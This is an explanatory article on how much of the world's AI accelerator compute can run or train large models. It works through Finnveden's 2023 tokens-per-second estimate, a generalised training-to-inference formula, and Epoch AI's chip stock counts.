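# How much of the world's AI compute can run large models, how much can train them, and what this does to tokens per second

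## What does a chip need in order to run or train a large model?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for matrix arithmetic, which makes up nearly all of an AI model's computation. The main examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. How many of those chips could help run a very large model, and how many could help train one?

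Some chips can't run a large model, and those that can don't all run it equally well, for reasons that involve both how models work and how chips work. Forecasters often ignore these differences when they estimate how much AI work the world could do. They divide the world's total computing speed by the computation needed to process a small piece of text. Lukas Finnveden made an estimate of this kind in 2023, with two caveats about hardware.

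### Models, tokens and arithmetic

A language model takes in and puts out text as tokens, which are pieces that average a little less than an English word. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful example because its dimensions are public. It has about 1 trillion parameters, but according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), only 32 billion of them are active for any one token. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of its network consists of parallel blocks called "experts", and a small router sends each token through a few of them. Computation per token therefore scales with the active parameters, about 3% of the total, but memory has to hold all 1 trillion parameters because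 the next token may need different experts.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and the total work in a computation is measured in FLOPs. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can do in a second.

A chip's speed and the memory a model needs both depend on the number format. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, an 8-bit number one byte, and a 4-bit number half a byte, so Kimi's weights fill 2,000 GB, 1,000 GB or 500 GB respectively. Epoch AI says that, as a rough rule, halving the number of bits also doubles a chip's arithmetic throughput. Over the past decade developers have moved from 32-bit formats to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, which leaves little room for further reductions.

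Any count of the world's computing power therefore has to fix a number format first. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because AI companies now use that format widely for training and inference. It warns that the unit is an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications. The unit also doesn't account for a chip's memory.

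### Four properties of a chip

Four properties largely decide what a chip can do with a large model. The table lists them for the standard server version of the H100.

| Property | What it limits | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | How fast the chip can calculate | 1,979 trillion per second at 8 bits |
| Memory capacity | How much of a model, and of its users' data, the chip can hold | 80 GB |
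| Memory bandwidth | How fast that data reaches the arithmetic units | 3.35 TB per second |
| Links to other chips | How well a group of chips can share one model | 900 GB per second |

The first row lists 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but Nvidia's product page advertises 3,958 trillion. According to a datasheet footnote from Nvidia (2024), the advertised speed assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips weights that are zero in a fixed pattern, and it halves without that mode. Most large models do not use sparsity, so the lower, "dense" figure is the right baseline. Even the dense figure is a maximum, and the share of it that goes to useful work is called the chip's utilisation.

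Memory capacity here means high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor. HBM is a compromise between SRAM and ordinary DRAM. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, the SRAM inside a processor is extremely fast but takes up too much room per byte, while DRAM is dense and cheap but lacks bandwidth. The chip company Cerebras relies on SRAM. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*, its processor, which is the size of a dinner plate, holds 44 GB, little more than half the HBM beside a single H100.

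Headline comparisons of chips leave out memory bandwidth more often than any other property. At 3.35 TB per second, an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory once. In the time it takes to fetch one byte, it could do about 590 8-bit operations. Unless the software uses each byte in several hundred operations, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time.

Chip designers have found arithmetic easier to speed up than memory. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older Epoch AI study, found that computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took about four. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. But in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's total memory bandwidth was growing faster than its total computing speed, at 4.1× a year against 3.4×. The gap can therefore narrow, though chips from the years when memory lagged are still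 in service.

Links between chips matter because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Kimi's weights, even at 4 bits each, would not fit in the memory of six H100s. Operators split such a model over several chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results for every token. VentureBeat describes that traffic as a bottleneck for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A group of chips with links fast enough to act almost as one is called a scale-up domain. An H100 server usually has eight chips in its domain, Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 72, and a pod of Google TPUs can have more. Slower connections can join any number of chips, but the H100's PCIe interface carries only 128 GB per second, a seventh of what its fast links carry.

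The size of the domain can matter even when the chips are the same. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and inter-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip has about 1.9 times as much capacity on Li's index in a 72-chip rack as in a group of eight. That figure is modelled for one kind of work, long sessions with AI agents. The chip's capacity would look nearly the same in both setups if it were measured in H100-equivalents.

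### What happens in a training step

Training repeats the same cycle many times. In the forward pass, the chips run a large batch of text through every layer of the model to predict each next token. In the backward pass, they measure the error and work back through the layers to compute the gradients, which are how much a small change in each weight would have changed the error. The weight update then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the next cycle starts with the new weights.

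The cost of this follows from simple matrix algebra. Take one layer with a weight matrix W and an input x, so that its output is Wx. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition: 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two products of the same size. One carries the error back to the layer below, and the other gives the gradient for W itself. That adds 4 FLOP. The update comes only once per batch, so its cost per token is negligible. Hence the standard rules of thumb:

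- Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.
- Inference, which needs only the forward pass, takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

For Kimi, that means roughly 192 billion FLOP per token in training and 64 billion per token in use. One H100 cannot run Kimi, because the model does not fit in its memory. The forecasters' method would still credit the chip with about 31,000 Kimi tokens per second, because it only divides the chip's 8-bit peak by the FLOP needed per token. Forecasters also use the compute needed for one token as a general unit of AI work, called a token-equivalent, even where the work is not text.

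The rules count only multiplication by weights, but models also use computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones. In the formula Epoch AI uses, the computation for attention per token rises in proportion to the length of the text before it. The omission is small for short texts, but not for an agent with a hundred thousand tokens of history.

In training, thousands of tokens flow through the same weight matrix at once, so a chip uses each weight it fetches for many calculations, as Peake points out in *AI Chip Architectures*, a survey of current designs. This suits accelerators well and makes peak FLOP/s a fair first guide to speed. But Peake puts the training of a frontier model at about 10²⁵ multiply-and-add pairs, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 320 years at peak speed. Developers therefore have to spread the job over many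 thousands of chips, which have to combine their gradients at every update. Training also needs several times as much memory per parameter as inference, because the chips must also store gradients, the optimiser's running records and the intermediate results of the forward pass.

### What happens when a model answers

Inference, the use of a finished model, has two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel. As in the forward pass of training, the chip uses each weight for many tokens, and arithmetic limits the speed. Prefill also fills the KV cache, a record of earlier tokens that the model keeps so it does not have to process them again.

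During decode, the stage that writes the answer, the model must finish each token before starting the next. For a single user, each new token requires reading the KV cache and every active weight from memory, and each weight is used only once per token. An H100 could do 590 operations for each byte it reads, but here it does about two. Its arithmetic units are therefore mostly idle, and memory bandwidth limits the speed.

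Operators recover much of the loss by batching, which means serving many requests together so that one pass over the weights yields a token for each user. The batch size is the number of requests that one copy of the model serves at once. Spare memory determines how large the batch can be, because users share the weights but each needs a separate KV cache. In Epoch AI's model of Kimi, the cache for an 8,000-token input takes about 280 MB. By the same arithmetic, a 128,000-token input takes about 4.5 GB per user, and the system has to read all of it at every step.

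### Three meanings of "usable"

Whether a chip can "run" a model has at least three different answers, and estimates of the world's AI capacity often slide between them.

The weakest test is whether the model fits, meaning that some group of chips has enough memory for the weights and at least one user's cache. Almost any accelerator passes if the group can be arbitrarily large and its links arbitrarily slow. The test is informative only if the group has to be a scale-up domain that someone has built.

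A more demanding standard is that the model runs fast enough for its users. Epoch AI sets the floor at 35 tokens per second for each user, a rough judgment based on spot checks of commercial services in the first half of 2026, most of which ran at between 30 and 60. A higher floor can greatly reduce a chip's total output. On SemiAnalysis' benchmark page *Kimi K2.6 GB200 vs H200*, Nvidia's GB200 delivers 8,980 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 64 tokens per second, at a cost of $0.06 per million tokens. When each user gets 141, the same chip delivers 733, about a twelfth as many, at $0.70. SemiAnalysis had no results at those speeds for the H200, an older Nvidia chip, though it may still be able to reach them.

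A user's experience depends on the wait for the first token as well as the speed of the tokens that follow. Some engineers therefore measure goodput, which Nexithon Technologies defines as the number of requests per unit of time that meet every target for waiting time and speed. Past a certain load, total output can keep rising while goodput falls.

The third standard is that the chip's output must be worth the electricity it uses. A chip that its owner has already paid for can meet this standard with quite modest output. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts the total draw of a data centre at roughly twice that of its chips. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run an H100 at full power costs about 11 cents an hour. The standard is much harder to meet where power is scarce, because an old chip then takes up electricity that a newer one could use. According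 to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems independently, has a benchmark for this constraint that counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt while each agent stays within set limits on speed and waiting time.

A chip can pass one of these tests and fail another. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), an Edinburgh and Imperial College benchmark of chips from several makers, found that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same."

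The most useful measure for estimating world capacity combines the first two tests. The usable share is the part of the world's accelerator FLOP/s on hardware that can hold a given model and serve it at an acceptable speed. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, stresses that the ratios of computation to memory bandwidth and to memory capacity vary substantially with the model's architecture and with its use, whether as a chatbot or as an agent that operates a computer. No single percentage can therefore describe the usable share of the 20 million chips. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits. Owners of an Nvidia H100 can divide it into as many as seven separate 10 GB slices, each of which could hold a copy of that model. Kimi K2.6 needs 125 times as much memory as the smaller model, even before it serves any requests.

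## How many tokens per second does a training budget buy?

Training a large model takes vastly more computation than answering a question with it, so a developer who has just finished a training run has enough chips to run many copies of the model at once. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that if the world trained the largest model it could, the chips used for training could then produce about 23 million tokens per second.

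### From the world's chips to 23 million tokens

The calculation has four steps.

1. In early 2023 the world's GPUs and TPUs could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
2. Finnveden supposes that the world would want to run roughly human-level AI on at least a quarter of that, or 10²¹ FLOP/s. These chips spend a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds) training one model, which comes to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP at peak speed.
3. The model gets 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which Finnveden doubles to 12 because he expects GPUs to reach only 50% utilisation. The run then costs 12 × N × 20N = 240N² FLOP, and the budget pays for about 11 trillion parameters.
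4. The chips switch to inference. A token now costs 2 FLOP per parameter, or 4 after the same doubling, which makes about 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOP for the whole model. Dividing 10²¹ by that gives 22.4 million tokens per second, or 23 million with Finnveden's rounding.

(Anyone who checks the post will find 16 trillion parameters in its last line of arithmetic, which does not give 23 million. Step 3 gives 16 trillion without the allowance for utilisation, so the number is probably left over from an earlier draft.)

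The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained in 2022 after studying how best to divide a fixed training budget between model size and data. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* reanalyzed that study and found that one of DeepMind's estimates fit the data poorly and was inconsistent with the ratio of 20, whereas Epoch AI's own fit supports that ratio.

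The figure for the world's chips is much less certain. It very probably comes from AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), which estimated 3.98 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. AI Impacts multiplied each year's spending on GPUs by the speed that a dollar bought, then removed the chips that had probably worn out, assuming a GPU lasts about six years. Google's TPUs make up less than 1% of the total. The market reports behind the estimate seem to cover GPUs of every kind, including the integrated graphics in Apple devices, and the speeds are probably peak speeds, mostly for 32-bit arithmetic. The 4 × 10²¹ therefore measures the capacity of the world's graphics hardware, most of which was not bought for AI, and can't be converted precisely into H100-equivalents.

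Finnveden also converts the total of 23 million tokens per second into about 500,000 streams of text, assuming that each copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second. He was "pretty unsure" about the 50. The fastest published speed for Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, was about 34 tokens per second, and users of GPT-4 typically got 20 or fewer. A later reviewer of the post observed that 100 had become common for frontier models, and that specialised hardware could reach about 1,000 on Llama 405B, a large open model from Meta. At 100 tokens per second, the same total would make only 230,000 streams, but the total would probably fall, since a chip that gives each user more speed usually produces fewer tokens overall.

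### Why it is a floor

Finnveden presents the 23 million as a rough lower bound. If a developer trains on just 1% of the 10²¹ FLOP/s, the model is ten times smaller and each token takes a tenth as much compute. Running that model on the full 10²¹ FLOP/s then yields ten times as many tokens. Output also rises if the stock of chips grows. With four times the chips, the developer can train a model twice as large and still generate twice as many tokens.

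Extending the training run from 12 months to 15 would lower the floor by only about a tenth. Finnveden cites an analysis that puts the longest sensible run at 14 to 15 months, because a developer who started later would have better hardware and algorithms and would overtake anyone still training.

The floor is more vulnerable to a change in how models learn. If a new method needed only a quarter as many tokens per parameter, developers would spend the same budget on a model twice as large, and output would halve. Finnveden notes that the bound holds as long as sample efficiency does not improve significantly. Data could also run short. His 11-trillion-parameter model needs about 220 trillion training tokens, several times as many as any of the recent open models discussed below used.

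### The general formula

Finnveden's calculation uses one group of chips, at one utilisation, for both jobs. To see what happens when the chips differ, let N be the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the training time in seconds. The chips that train the model have a combined peak speed of Rₜ and a utilisation of uₜ. The chips that run it have Rᵢ and uᵢ. Training has to supply 6ND FLOP, so

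Rₜ × uₜ × T = 6 × N × D

Inference costs 2N FLOP per token, so

tokens per second = (Rᵢ × uᵢ) / (2 × N)

Solving the first equation for N and putting the result into the second gives

**tokens per second = 3 × (D / T) × (Rᵢ × uᵢ) / (Rₜ × uₜ)**

The model's size cancels out. The chips process D/T tokens per second during training, and they can process three times as many without the backward pass. The last fraction, which we call the mismatch factor, is the useful computing power available for inference divided by the useful computing power that trained the model.

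If the rates and utilisations are equal, the mismatch factor is 1. With D = 20N, a year at a full 10²¹ FLOP/s is then enough to train a model with 16 trillion parameters on 320 trillion tokens, and the formula gives about 31 million tokens per second. Finnveden got 23 million mainly because he assumed 50% utilisation, which cancels out of the mismatch factor but lowers D. Running the chips at half speed for a year reduces the model size, the training tokens and the output each by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2). Rounding accounts for the rest of the gap.

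Because of the same square root, the estimate of tokens per second varies less than the compute figure it starts from. AI Impacts' range for the world's GPUs and TPUs runs from 1.4 × 10²¹ to 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than a factor of five. Finnveden's steps convert that to between 13 million and 31 million tokens per second, a factor of about 2.4.

### Chips that can run a model but not train it

The ratio Rᵢ/Rₜ is greater than 1 if more of the world's chips can run the model than can train it. The ratio uᵢ/uₜ is less than 1 if chips do less useful arithmetic per second serving users than training, which tends to happen during decode.

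Suppose Finnveden's model was trained at 50% utilisation, and the chips able to run it have twice the combined peak speed of the chips that trained it. If they reach 25% utilisation when serving users, the mismatch factor is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and output stays at about 23 million tokens per second. If they reach only 10%, the factor is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and output drops to about 9 million. The percentages are invented, but the first case shows that a forecast that ignores hardware can give the right number because two large errors offset each other. Such a forecast will go wrong as soon as one of those errors changes.

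Training utilisation is itself quite variable. Nesov, a commentator on AI scaling, quotes Meta's announcement that its Llama 4 Behemoth model ran at 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on 32,000 GPUs, and works out that this is only about 20% of what an H100 can do at 8 bits. With a uₜ that low, inference could run at 20% as well without any loss in the formula. (Nesov puts Behemoth's training at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Finnveden's imagined run would do about 300 times as much useful work.)

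The speed gain from a smaller number format is easy to count twice. If a developer trains with 16-bit arithmetic and serves the model at 8 bits, the same chip has twice the peak speed for inference. An analyst can count this as a higher Rᵢ, or measure both jobs against the 8-bit peak and count it as a lower uₜ. Doing both would overstate output by a factor of two.

Finnveden dealt with hardware in a footnote, which contains two caveats:

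- Many of the world's GPUs could not run such a large model efficiently, for example because they lack the memory, so 25% of the world's compute "is probably an overestimate."
- Specialised hardware matters much more for training than for inference. If ordinary GPUs keep supplying most of the world's FLOP/s, there will probably be many that can run a model but couldn't have trained it, and this pushes token output up.

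The two caveats have opposite effects, and the footnote gives no size for either. The memory problem is certainly real for a model like this one, because 11 trillion parameters at 8 bits take up 11 TB, or the memory of about 140 H100s. The 25% figure doesn't account for this problem. Finnveden introduced it as a guess about how much computing power people would want to give to human-level AI, and the share that could run the model might be much smaller, such as 5%.

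The shares in this example are made up. If 25% of the world's FLOP/s could both train and run the model, output would be 22 million tokens per second. If the share were 10% for both, output would be 14 million. If 25% could run the model but only 10% could train it, output would rise from 22 million to 35 million, partly because the model would have 7 trillion parameters instead of 11 trillion. Coming from a smaller model, each token would presumably be worth less.

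The argument about specialised hardware also depends on ordinary GPUs dominating the supply. They clearly did in AI Impacts' count, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the mix may be quite different now.

### Kimi K2 and the drift away from Chinchilla

Few developers of open models still train the way Finnveden assumed. An August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown 3.1× a year since 2022, and that recent models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule suggests. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* shows that the change was already visible in mid-2024, when Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B was trained on 26 tokens per parameter and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B on 96.

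Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of K2.6, is a convenient test of the formula. According to Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is 475 tokens per active parameter. By the 6ND rule, pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The report's account of pre-training doesn't include the training time, so we have to assume a value for T. With a 90-day run and a mismatch factor of 1, the formula gives 3 × 15.5 trillion / 7.8 million seconds, or about 6 million tokens per second. If the run took a year, the result would be 1.5 million, because a slower run needs fewer chips.

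Moonshot used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, and did its arithmetic at 16 bits. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the 90-day run would need about 1,000 H800s. Each would then have to deliver 6,000 tokens per second at inference, a fifth of the 31,000 suggested by an H100's peak 8-bit speed.

Other recent models are also far from 20 tokens per parameter. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says the Korean company SKT trained A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters, on about 8.5 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek says it pre-trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens. The table's last column applies the formula to each model with the same 90-day run and a mismatch factor of 1.

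| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per second from the training chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.5 million |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 260 | 3.3 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 475 | 6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 650 | 12 million |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training budget was about three times Kimi K2's, so isolating the effect of extra data requires a comparison at a fixed budget. Moonshot could have spent Kimi K2's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the Chinchilla way, training a model with about 160 billion parameters, all active, on 3.2 trillion tokens. The same chips would then have produced about a fifth as many tokens per second as with Kimi K2. In general, for a fixed budget and training time, tokens per second rise with the square root of the number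 of training tokens per active parameter.

At Kimi K2's ratio, Finnveden's budget would yield about 110 million tokens per second instead of 22 million, from a model with 2.3 trillion active parameters. If 3% of its parameters were active, as in Kimi K2, the model would have 73 trillion in total. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 73 TB, compared with 11 TB for Finnveden's model. The switch to mixture-of-experts models therefore multiplies token output by five on paper but increases the memory needed for the weights more than sixfold, so Finnveden's caveat about memory matters more now than it did in 2023.

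Developers have good reason to accept that trade-off. *Kimi K2* describes experiments with sparsity, the ratio of total experts to those active for each token. To reach the same error, a model with a sparsity of 8 needed 1.69 times as much training computation as one with a sparsity of 48. But higher sparsity makes the infrastructure more complex, according to the paper.

The formula is also inaccurate for long inputs. Moonshot did most of Kimi K2's pre-training on passages of 4,096 tokens, where attention takes little computation. Its engineers calculated that at 128,000 tokens, doubling the number of attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention) would raise inference computation by 83%. Attention must therefore account for most of the computation at that length, and each token requires several times the 2 FLOP per active parameter that the formula assumes.

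Newer models don't always need less computation per token. Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, has 104 billion active parameters, so it needs about three times as much computation per token as Kimi K2. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports roughly 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than Kimi K2. Such a gain would lower D, and with it the output of the training chips, if it came from needing fewer training tokens, but it would not change D if it came from needing fewer parameters.

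### Long tasks and reasoning models

So far a model has learned something from every token it reads. Finnveden also considers training in which it learns only at the end of a longer task, and adds a parameter H, the horizon length, for the number of token-equivalents that go into one data point. Training then costs H times as much, but running the model for one token costs the same as before, so the formula gains a factor of H:

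token-equivalents per second = 3 × H × (D / T) × (Rᵢ × uᵢ) / (Rₜ × uₜ)

where D now counts data points. His examples show how quickly this grows. A model with 100 trillion parameters, trained for a year with H = 1, leaves behind enough chips for 200 million token-equivalents per second. With three months of training and a horizon of one hour, the figure is about 1 trillion. Those examples let the budget grow with H. For a fixed budget the gain is only the square root of H, because the developer can afford fewer parameters: H = 100 turns Finnveden's 11 trillion parameters into 1.1 trillion, and his 23 million tokens per second into about 230 million.

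Finnveden noted that 23 million token-equivalents per second far exceeds the number of human AI researchers, so if one token were worth as much as one second of a researcher's thinking, AI research would already be more than fully automated. He therefore expected AI to overtake humans in research earlier, while each token is still worth much less than that, by thinking at length, splitting problems into small parts and generating many candidate solutions. He thought this might make early systems easier to supervise, since people could follow the individual steps. He also noted that the argument depends on numbers or speed making up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, a large token count is a poor guide to how much research gets done.

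Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, can use many tokens on a single task. Commenters on the post collected early figures. One system that fixed software bugs on the SWE-bench test used a median of 2.6 million tokens per fix, and a tenth of its fixes took at least about 12 million. OpenAI's o3 used about 170 times as many tokens to raise its score on the ARC puzzles from 75.7% to 87.5%. At 2.6 million tokens per fix, Finnveden's 23 million tokens per second would complete about nine bug fixes a second, which is still a lot of software but far less than 23 million workers would produce.

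The post's reviewer argued that using more inference compute can make a system qualitatively better, so the result may not resemble "lots of mediocre thinking." Finnveden replied that a long chain of weak steps can still fit that description. But he conceded that o3 may involve enough end-to-end training on long reasoning to weaken his hopes that developers would mostly avoid such training and that supervision would therefore stay easy. He also suggested that, instead of using token-equivalents as the main measure, he would compare total inference FLOP with the FLOP a model uses before it produces something a human can read or before it gets feedback.

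For capacity estimates, tokens per task have become as important as tokens per second. Token demand already appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

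## How much AI compute exists, and how is it divided between training and inference?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI accelerators with a combined speed of about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At the H100's dense 8-bit speed, that is 4 × 10²² FLOP/s, ten times the number Finnveden started from in 2023. The number of chips was also about 20 million, because the average accelerator happened to be about as fast as an H100, though many were far slower or far faster.

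After a chip is sold, it has to be built into a server, installed in a data centre and connected to power before it can run. If that takes three months, the chips running at the end of 2025 were the ones sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it takes six months, the figure drops to about 12 million.

The evidence on this delay is thin. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. But Nvidia may book a sale before a cloud company receives anything, because many chips go to a server maker first. Some delays also affect the whole industry at once. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems for months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a central assumption of one quarter, with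 a range of half a quarter to two quarters. This makes 16 million a better guess than the more cautious 12 million.

### How the counts are made

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI mostly estimates them from revenue. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from AI computing hardware and related services in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue between chip models, relying mainly on what Nvidia's executives told investors, and divides each part by an average price, which was about $28,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024. If Nvidia actually charged 10% less than Epoch AI assumed, it sold about 11% more chips than estimated.

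Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offer a check on this method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300), excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure, and each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, so taking Huang's figures literally would raise the world total by a little under 1 million H100e, or about 5%.

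Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google buys them for its own use. Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, and estimates that Google paid it about $12–13 billion for TPUs in 2025. To convert this into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of each from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at 50–65%. That range alone changes the estimated price, and so the number of chips, by about 40%.

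Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon has already been wrong once. In January 2026 it used analysts' reports and satellite images of data centres to put the total for Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, at 2.5 million. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, a larger error than most of the database's ranges cover, since Epoch AI says its 90% intervals typically extend about 1.5× in either direction.

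Estimates of Huawei's chip numbers come from outside analysts and vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 Ascend chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate is also about 800,000. If the Commerce Department is right, China's capacity is much lower, but the world total falls by only about 2%.

The count also excludes gaming GPUs, chips for self-driving cars, Nvidia's lower-grade L40, and accelerators from smaller AI chip designers such as Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI thinks all these smaller AI chip lines together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because a company of AMD's scale would be hard to miss.

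The database also omits chips from before 2022 and never removes chips that have worn out. Neither affects the total much, because sales have grown so fast. The chips in the database from before 2024 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so if owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the total would be only 8% lower.

### What the stock consists of

The table adds up the quarterly estimates Epoch AI published in January 2026, with Trainium2 corrected to Amazon's figure. It runs to about October 2025 for Nvidia and Google, to September for AMD and to December for Amazon and Huawei. The total is about 17.3 million H100e.

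| Chip family | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.5 million | 2.5 | 6.4 million | 37% |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800) | 4.4 million | 1.0 | 4.4 million | 26% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 million | 0.15 | 0.2 million | 1% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 million | 0.3 | 0.3 million | 2% |
| Google TPU v7 | 0.1 million | 2.3 | 0.2 million | 1% |
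| Google TPU v6e | 2.3 million | 0.9 | 2.1 million | 12% |
| Google TPU v5p | 0.7 million | 0.5 | 0.3 million | 2% |
| Google TPU v5e and older | 2.7 million | 0.2 | 0.5 million | 3% |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 million | 1.3 | 1.0 million | 6% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million | 0.7 | 0.9 million | 5% |
| Older Amazon chips | 0.2–1.0 million | 0.2 | 0.1 million | 1% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.3 million | 0.6 | 0.7 million | 4% |

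The A800, H800 and H20 are versions that Nvidia made for China under American export controls. The H20 is a much slower Hopper, so 1.5 million of them add little to total compute. The table omits Cambricon, a Chinese designer with about 135,000 chips.

Most of the gap between 17.3 million and 20 million is chips that Nvidia and Google bought or sold in the last two months of the year. Epoch AI says Nvidia alone had passed 13 million H100e by the end of December, compared with 11.4 million in the table. Nearly all of the increase must have been Blackwell chips, so they probably made up about 40% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

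A chip family's share of the world's AI compute depends heavily on whether one counts chips or FLOP/s. Blackwells are about 13% of the chips but 37% of the FLOP/s. The slowest families (the H20, the A100 and A800, and the TPU v5e and older) make up more than a quarter of the chips but only 6% of the FLOP/s, so even if none of them could run a large model, the other chips would still provide 94% of the world's FLOP/s.

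Epoch AI classes Google's v5e and v6e TPUs as optimised for inference, and the v5p and v7 as built for training. By that division, more than 80% of Google's TPU capacity in the table was in inference chips. The division is based on what the chips were designed for, and Google may well have used them differently.

### How fast it is growing

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. The first is 3.3× a year since 2022, which Epoch AI presents as growth in total available computing capacity, although it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The second, from October 2026, is 2.5× a year since 2024. The rates differ mainly because the first includes 2023, when Epoch AI says sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant.

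Adding up the quarterly estimates gives a cumulative stock of about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 6.7 million at the end of 2024. The stock quadrupled in 2024 and tripled in 2025. The true growth in 2024 was slightly lower, because the counts for AMD, Amazon and Huawei only begin that year. After a surge in sales, a stock grows faster than sales for a while because it starts from a small base, and then it slows towards the growth rate of sales.

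Sales in 2025 were about 13 million H100e. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times that, or 33 million, the stock will end the year at about 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. In May 2026, Epoch AI forecast growth of about 3× for the year, though it noted that the planned rise in spending could mean growth of 2× to 3×, or a year-end stock of 40 to 60 million H100e.

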